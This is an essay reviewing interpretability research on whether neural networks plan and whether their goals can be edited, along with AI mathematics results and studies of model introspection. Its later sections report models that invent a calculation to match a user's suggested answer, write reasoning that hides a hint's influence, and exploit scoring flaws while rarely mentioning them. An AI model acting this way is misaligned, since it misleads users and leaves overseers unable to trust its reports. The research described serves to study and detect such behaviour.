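Researchers can try to edit an artificial neural network's goal because they can read and overwrite any number it computes. Since 2023, they have tried this with networks that solve mazes, play games and write poetry.

Each network raises three separate questions:

- Does it look ahead, by representing later steps and using them to choose the next one?
- Can a researcher change its goal with a single internal edit?
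- Does the same machinery serve unrelated goals?

If a network looks ahead, something like the process claim is true of it, and the carry-over claim gains some support. Only machinery that serves unrelated goals would support the single-mechanism claim. Looking ahead doesn't make a network a general planner, though people often treat it as evidence of one. Route-finding software, for example, looks ahead but can only plan routes.

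To find out what a network represents, researchers usually train a probe, a small program that predicts something from the network's internal activity. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, warns that a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Researchers trained probes that seemed to detect "king safety" inside the chess program AlphaZero, but king safety tends to vary with other things, such as the number of pieces left on the board, which the probes may have detected instead. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test this, researchers also change the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

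### Two goals in a maze

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined this network in a project that Alex Turner supervised. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach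 it. This fits shard theory, in which nearby cheese would activate one influence on the network's decisions.

About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of numbers, each laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, the highest numbers marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these 11 grids with copies from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. It changed in 11% when the copies came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

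The researchers then raised one number out of 32,768, at a position they chose, and the network often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found. They also had trouble steering it to squares far from its usual path to the corner.

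One edit therefore partly redirected the network, but it did so by changing where the network represented the cheese as being, which is more like changing a belief than changing a goal. A hungry driver who hears that a restaurant has moved will take a different road but still want dinner. Wentworth's proposal would require a researcher to make a system competently pursue a new goal. The study also didn't test whether the network represented its future moves, and the network had only learned to solve mazes.

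### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. The network is a transformer that takes in a position and suggests a move in one pass. It learned from the output of an earlier version that used the search program, and it plays at a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

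The researchers wanted positions that were hard to solve by rules of thumb, so they kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, which looks like a simple loss to a player who considers only the current position, but after Black's pawn captures it, White's rook delivers checkmate.

The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position that called for a different move, then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying the activity for the square where the player's second move would land (the rook's square, in the example) made the correct first move much less likely. The average effect would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares unrelated to the first move or the alteration would reduce it only to about 37%.

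The network uses about 1.5 million numbers to set how much each square draws on information from the others. One of these numbers controls how much information flows from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting it to zero was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

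This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. Most of the puzzles involved an opponent capturing on the square of the first move, as the pawn does in the example, and the effects were weaker in the others. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which is what they would call search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela does consider alternatives, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.

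Looking ahead doesn't always determine the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles where the network ends up giving the correct move little probability, to see whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. The paper concludes that learned priors, or expectations about which moves are usually good, override the look-ahead. Skade's absent-minded driver makes a similar mistake.

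None of these studies tried to give Leela a different goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible. Leela also looks ahead partly by using knowledge of how chess pieces move, which would not help it plan a grocery trip. Jenner and colleagues found 22 components that follow a knight's moves, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. When they stopped the relevant components from passing on information about where the later move would land, the correct move became much less likely in most puzzles.

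### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learns the game from rewards, without a built-in model of its rules. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, so they suspected that it was planning.

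In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained such a network and used probes to detect where it would push each box. The probes predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing the network's activity to send a box in a particular direction worked about 49% of the time. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the rate was 82.5%.

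The network also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, even though every step reduced its reward. When the researchers made it wait six steps before moving, about three-quarters of this early circling disappeared. The network had apparently learned to walk in circles to gain time for planning.

A network can have a plan without having searched for one. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number inside the network that represented how good each plan was, and didn't find one. The puzzles where extra thinking time helped the network were also not the ones where A* had to explore more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

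In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They edited a similar network's activity to mark the short route as unused and point towards the start of the long one. At the layer where this worked best, the network took the long route in 98.8% of cases when moving itself and in 80.6% when pushing a box. With random edits of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The probes also showed plans growing from the boxes and the targets at the same time, as in bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem.

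*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how this happens. Some of the network's grids each stand for one direction, and a high number on a square means a box there will go that way. Fixed connections extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. When two paths compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 grids that hold paths reduced the network's solve rate by about 58%, while wiping 37 other grids reduced it by about 11%.

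Suppose each end of a path grows by one square per round. A route of six squares will join up after three rounds and a route of ten after five, so the network will usually take the shorter route, even if no part of it calculates length. This bias toward short routes is therefore part of the process that builds plans, and a researcher who wanted to reverse it would not find a stored goal to replace.

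This account is the best support for the process claim from inside a trained network. The network builds competing partial plans, drops bad ones and settles on one, though nobody programmed it to. The 2025 paper calls it a mesa-optimizer, the term from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and compares the strength of a path to an estimate of its value. This comparison makes the negative finding of 2024 less persuasive, but it is loose because the numbers don't include a penalty for longer paths.

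The edits changed the network's plans but not its goal of putting boxes on targets. In the 2024 study, the network usually made a better plan once the researchers stopped interfering, as one would expect if its goal had stayed the same. An edit that changed the goal might, for example, make the network try to push every box into a corner and succeed at that on new puzzles.

The planning extends well beyond the puzzles used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 one by strengthening the connections that extend paths. Bush and colleagues also found planning in agents playing a small version of Pac-Man. But finding a similar method in two games doesn't show that one network can plan for unrelated purposes, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

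### Planning ahead to a rhyme

Language models do many kinds of tasks, so they are a better place to look for a general planner. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognizable concept, such as a particular word or rhyme. They used the copy to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing the original model's activity.

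Given a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" feature also made the model more likely to write "like" in the middle of the line and so begin a comparison. Replacing the planned word with "green" worked only when the researchers made the edit at the line break.

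The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which it had clearly composed to suit the new word. But "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the edit replaced the planned ending at the expense of the rhyme. To change the model's goal, a researcher would have to make it aim for something else, such as avoiding rhymes, and then see whether it chose suitable words itself.

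Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The model may not have planned ahead in the others, or the method may have missed the plans. The researchers also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The study has better evidence of shared machinery in its work on addition, which is unrelated to planning. One feature helps the model add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature is active when the model predicts the end time of an astronomical measurement or completes the date in a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. Different tasks share this small part of the model, as they share the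 colour patterns in the monkeys' brains.

### Rhymes in other models

Researchers soon looked for the same kind of planning elsewhere. *What's the plan?* (2026) used much simpler methods and found that, across many models, editing a model's activity in advance could influence a later rhyme or the answer to a question.

A stricter test gave a mostly negative result. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and they did better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui swapped activity between runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The other models contained a prediction of the rhyme at the line break but didn't appear to use it, which is the danger that *Searching for Search* describes. The two results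 may be compatible, because a strong enough intervention can change what a model writes even if the model doesn't normally use that activity to plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning. A model plans only if it represents a future word, this representation causes it to write that word, and the representation also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", the model must first write "an".

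The study tested five Qwen-3 models. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made correct choices of "an" less likely. Making those features five times as strong helped models that had failed, including some of the smaller ones.

The same models planned much less in rhyming couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models towards a different rhyme, the models used it about 40% of the time. To check whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word and had the steered model supply another. It produced the new rhyme about as often after the original line as after the line it had written while steered, so the models had chosen a rhyme in advance but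 hadn't written towards it.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have "piecemeal planning abilities" and lack a unified mechanism. Models first learn to plan on common tasks that have a large effect on training error, and a model may plan the word "accountant" and write "an" before it without planning a line of verse. The mechanisms often follow the same pattern, in which features for the planned word activate others that adjust the words before it, but two circuits can follow this pattern without sharing any parts.

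These results are evidence against a single planner in small language models, but weaker evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Planning increased with model size in the Qwen-3 family, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual training method does little to encourage planning. During this training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts the next word. Today's leading models are also trained partly through rewards for their own writing, which requires them to continue from their mistakes. That may push them towards more planning, though not necessarily towards one planner for everything.

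### Search or a bag of heuristics

*Searching for Search* gives several reasons to expect little search inside a transformer. A transformer's fixed series of layers rules out long searches in a single pass. It must also learn the same operation five times if it needs it at five stages, which weakens Wentworth's argument that search is compact. The essay raises the possibility that transformers use "a giant bag of heuristics" and nothing that should be called search.

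The game-playing networks fit this reasoning rather well. The clearest search is in the Sokoban network, which runs the same three layers three times for every move and can therefore reuse its path-building connections. Leela can't reuse layers, and its components for knights, bishops and rooks are spread fairly evenly across all 15 of them, so it may have had to learn similar operations repeatedly.

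A pure bag of heuristics no longer explains the results, however, because Leela and the Sokoban network represent future moves and depend on those representations. A rule that responded only to the current position wouldn't do that. The results better fit a more moderate view from a discussion of how to detect search in language models. One commenter there expected to find many specialized pieces of search that switch on in suitable contexts, and thought that models might gradually move from heuristics to using search for more and more tasks. From outside, a large enough collection of such pieces could look like one general planner. The gradual improvement of the Qwen-3 models is mild evidence for this view, which contradicts Ruthenis's claim that general intelligence is all or nothing.

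Wentworth can reply that these experiments would miss the kind of search he means. *Searching for Search* agrees with him that people often search through constraints and simplified problems, without listing complete solutions. If a network did the same, a probe for future moves or words might find nothing. It also warns that experiments often test a much narrower idea than the one the researcher cares about. Failing to find planned rhymes at a line break is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks general-purpose search.

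A better test would use one language model and several unrelated tasks, such as fixing a program, arranging a journey and writing a poem. Researchers would look for one place where an edit changes the model's goal in all three, and check that the model then pursues the new goals competently. Success would be strong evidence for the single-mechanism claim in that model and would make Wentworth's plan look practical. Failure would be harder to interpret. As the essay points out, nobody yet knows what form a goal takes inside a learned search process, so researchers might have looked for the wrong thing.

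## What AI systems do and what they say about their own reasoning

Ruthenis's argument also led to predictions about what language models would achieve, and anyone can check those without looking inside a network.

In the 2023 discussion of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis put the chance that GPT-4 was even weakly general at under 2%. The essay describes a language model as a tree of problem-solving modules. If a prompt says that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, the model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen a variable with that name. Ruthenis explains this by proposing that the model has an equation-solving module, with a blank for the variable's name, inside a larger mathematics module. In this account, the model can fill in the blanks and combine modules in countless ways, but only training can add a new module.

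Ruthenis relied partly on impressions, such as a "vague felt-sense" that all the models' ideas were stale. Another impression, described in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, was that such accounts of AI don't match how human thinking feels. In that essay, Ruthenis predicted that language models would make no "stellar scientific discoveries" in which they invented whole fields by themselves. Ruthenis expected anything better to need "a non-trivial design breakthrough", about as large as the step from the simplest neural networks to transformers, and thought this would probably come within ten years. But Ruthenis allowed that some very simple change might be enough.

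One commenter predicted instead that a good test would find a modest amount of fluid intelligence in the models of 2023 and more in later ones, with no sudden jump.

### Telling new ideas from recombined ones

Ruthenis proposed a test to distinguish between the two views. Researchers would choose an obscure field of mathematics with few practical uses, so that a model couldn't learn it indirectly from other material. They would train the model only on work published before some early date, then prompt it step by step through the field's later discoveries. Each step would be small, but together they would cover too much for the model to do in one step.

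Suppose the field has 20 later results, and the twelfth depends on a concept that mathematicians introduced for the seventh. A model that only recombines what it learned in training might manage the first few results but should then stall, because the later ones depend on concepts it would have had to form itself, keep in its notes and reuse.

### Mathematics in 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months. A few years earlier, people had mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025 the models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

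In some cases people contributed very little. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts, so adding ten variables multiplies the work by about a thousand. Most computer scientists assumed that, for any method, each added variable would increase the work by at least some fixed percentage. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, or short pieces of text. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

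Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that it posed to one internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and 27% settled special cases. Only 78 were counterexamples. In August, Gowers (2026) had reasoned in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models couldn't yet be better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. The October release looks much like that flood, though it included no results for more than nine in ten of the problems.

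These successes differ from Ruthenis's test in that the models had learned from the literature, including recent work, and nobody led them through small steps. The successes are better evidence in one respect, because the training data can't have contained solutions that nobody had found.

It is harder to tell whether the models formed new concepts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote about recognizing a favourite technique in two of OpenAI's solutions, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said the two problems could not be farther apart. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, thinks mathematicians should take communal pride in a model's new ideas. The 3-SAT paper cites work on tensors and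 on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, which suggests that it too combines ideas from distant fields.

All this is consistent with recombination, but recombining such distant ideas is hard. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed to apply an idea from a story about a fortress to a problem about a tumour minutes after reading it. Sauer also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. Disqualifying the models for reusing techniques would therefore disqualify most human research too.

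Inventing concepts may still be a separate skill. After the mathematician Jared Lichtman praised a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro as worthy of "The Book", an imaginary collection of perfect proofs, a participant in a discussion on Putera's page pointed out that research also means finding new definitions. Mathematicians could look for new definitions in Anthropic's 3-SAT result, which the company translated into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, because a Lean proof has to state every definition it uses. Counting how many are new and how often later steps rely on them would be close to the test Ruthenis wanted.

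### Whether the missing piece arrived

None of this shows that GPT-4 was general, so Ruthenis may have been right about that model. The prediction about discoveries has held up much less well. Ruthenis could defend it by saying that the design breakthrough has since happened. The obvious candidate is the combination of reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving problems, with long written reasoning before they answer.

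In the discussion of the December 2023 essay, Ruthenis restated its main point as a claim about what a model computes in one forward pass, the single trip through its layers that produces a token. A commenter answered that a model might plan poorly within one pass and still do research by reasoning in writing, and put the chance of AI that could automate research but not plan within a pass at about 15%. Another participant thought the chance was much higher, and cited a proof that even a very simple next-token predictor can in principle carry out any computation if its training examples spell out enough steps. This participant also imagined people who do all their conscious thinking in inner speech and would make great alignment researchers, which is an appeal to introspection from the other side of the argument.

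Written reasoning removes one of the limits that Ruthenis described. A model can define something on page 3 of its notes and use it on page 300, without any change to its parameters. On this reading, the notes hold the new modules that the network can't add to itself.

Ruthenis's later statements make the rescue difficult, however. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) named both methods and expected neither to lead to general intelligence. Reinforcement learning would not "meaningfully generalize" beyond tasks with answers that are easy to check, and reasoning that ran to millions of tokens probably wouldn't solve mathematics. Ruthenis described the models' abilities as scattered points, each covering a problem whose solution was in the training data and other problems close to it. Having called these methods insufficient in 2025, Ruthenis can't easily name them as the missing breakthrough now.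 The best results came from unreleased models, which may also contain some new design that outsiders don't know about.

*A Bear Case* made an exception for mathematics. Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved it, this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". AI hasn't solved mathematics, but it has made enough progress for the exception to matter. The essay's claim about easily checked answers could still be right, since a computer can check a proof but not a business plan. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, an essay on AI progress, treats the effect of language models on mathematics as mostly independent of their general progress.

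That separation would force Ruthenis to give up an earlier argument. In the first 2023 essay, Ruthenis argued that general intelligence can't specialize in mathematics, because a mind able to invent a new mathematical field could also invent deception. A commenter objected that autistic people, who are more common among mathematicians, tend to find it harder to infer other people's false beliefs. Ruthenis answered that autistic people have the full general mechanism but can't easily turn its conclusions into social instincts. This reply saves the theory by making it harder to test, since the same explanation could apply to a gap in any mind's abilities.

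So either the models became general through methods that Ruthenis thought inadequate, or original mathematics doesn't require generality. The steady gains from arithmetic to olympiads to open problems fit the rival forecast better than they fit a sudden jump, although the models could have changed internally before the effects were visible. The failed prediction shows that a system can do some of the same work as humans even when a knowledgeable observer is sure that it thinks differently. It doesn't show that Ruthenis was wrong about how human thinking feels, or even about how humans think.

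### A new goal in every prompt

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of OpenAI's 372 results. The agent is retargetable in its behaviour, because the same model pursued a different goal for each problem. The same is true of a commercial model that fixes a program and later plans a holiday.

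Several specialized planners can look like a single general one from the outside, so a language model's behavior doesn't settle which it has. The model could recognize the type of task and use mechanisms specific to that type, as the separate circuits for "an accountant" and for rhymes suggest.

Anthropic reports in detail how an agent worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. The model generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and checked each other's work. This produced a new lower bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function.

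The first attempt looks like Wentworth's babble and prune, and the second like dividing a problem into parts. Both are search, and the evidence for them is a log of commands rather than introspection. But this search took place in text, programs and messages between copies. The log therefore supports the process claim for the whole arrangement, but doesn't show how much the network searches within one pass.

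Prompting also differs from the edit that Wentworth has in mind. A client's instructions determine whether a contractor fits a kitchen or a bathroom, but they don't change the contractor's reason for following them, which is money. Similarly, a prompt gives the model a goal, but training determines what the model does with it. If training has given the model some other aim, such as producing answers that score well, changing the prompt doesn't change that aim, and the problem of inner alignment remains.

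### How a model explained its addition

Language models will also describe their own reasoning when asked. Researchers can then compare the description with a record of the computation, which is nearly impossible to do with people.

Lindsey and colleagues, who had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, also traced how it adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total at roughly 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The model combined these results to answer 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

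The model's explanation correctly describes how schools teach addition. The model presumably learned that explanation from text in which people explain sums, but it learned to add by being trained to predict the right number. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method it used.

The same researchers found a worse mismatch in a harder problem. They asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, saying that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. Internally, it had started from the suggested 4 and divided by 5 to find a cosine that would fit. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

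### Noticing an inserted concept

These failures don't prove that models never have access to their own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tests for such access directly. Lindsey recorded a model's activity while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity for the same text in ordinary letters, and treated the difference as a representation of capitals. Lindsey then inserted the concept by adding this difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

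In the successful trials, the model reported something unusual before it had written anything that gave the concept away. This timing matters because a model that had already started writing about shouting could infer from its own words, as any observer could, that something had pushed it towards shouting. Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best in the study, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials with the most suitable settings. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to notice anything.

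A positive report is therefore much more informative than silence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a researcher has inserted a concept, and the model detects 20% of inserted concepts. If its true false-alarm rate is 3%, which 100 trials without a false alarm can't rule out, a positive report raises the probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.03), or about 87%. If the model reports nothing, the probability only falls to about 45%.

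Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examined such reports in large open models in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026). The models could often tell that something had disturbed their activity, but they couldn't reliably identify what it was and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

### What written reasoning leaves out

A model writes its reasoning before reaching an answer, so the reasoning resembles thinking aloud more than explaining afterwards, but it can still be misleading. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then favoured (A) on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The written reasoning gave other grounds for the biased answers and almost never mentioned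 the pattern.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

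In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of six settings they mentioned it in under 2% of cases. Training with rewards for correct answers made models more candid in their reasoning at first, but the improvement levelled off.

These tests are severe because a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave models clues that took real work to use. The models' reasoning then nearly always showed that they had used them. This is consistent with the limit that a transformer's fixed number of layers places on how much it can compute in a single pass.

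Models also have little control over how they write their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning text, such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions in 61.9% of its final answers but in only 2.7% of its reasoning. This makes it less likely that the models in the hint experiments were deliberately hiding something. It is more likely that the hint's influence never passed through the text.

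The 14 million tokens behind the 3-SAT algorithm, about as many words as 100 novels, should therefore contain much of the reasoning that actually led to it, but readers of such work usually get something shorter. OpenAI published condensed accounts of the model's attempts for only ten of its 372 results, and Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these "reasoning traces". Claude explained how it reached the new bound for the zeta function, but it wrote that explanation afterwards, as Ana did with her tidy account of the piano. The log of 650 failed ideas is better evidence of how the model worked.

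### Accounts learned from other people

The addition example shows that a fluent, sensible and familiar account can describe a process that did not take place. Readers who recognize their own thinking in such an account learn only that it resembles the accounts people give. This weakens any argument that treats recognition as confirmation, whether the account comes from a model adding two numbers or an essayist planning a shopping trip.

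The model's wrong explanation does not show that people are equally wrong about themselves. How often human explanations are wrong has to be measured in experiments on humans. A child who explains carrying has usually learned to add that way, with a pencil, one step at a time. The child's explanation and method therefore come from the same lessons, whereas the model learned them separately. People can also remember some of the thoughts they had while reaching an answer, and the think-aloud research shows that what they say can help predict their choices.

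Another difficulty for the carry-over claim is that models learn from human descriptions of planning. If Claude describes its planning as looking for the tightest constraint and splitting the task into parts, this is weak evidence that AI plans as people do. Its training data includes thousands of people describing their planning in those words, so it would probably give the same description however it actually planned. The evidence would be stronger if a model still gave this description after researchers had removed every account of how people think from its training text.
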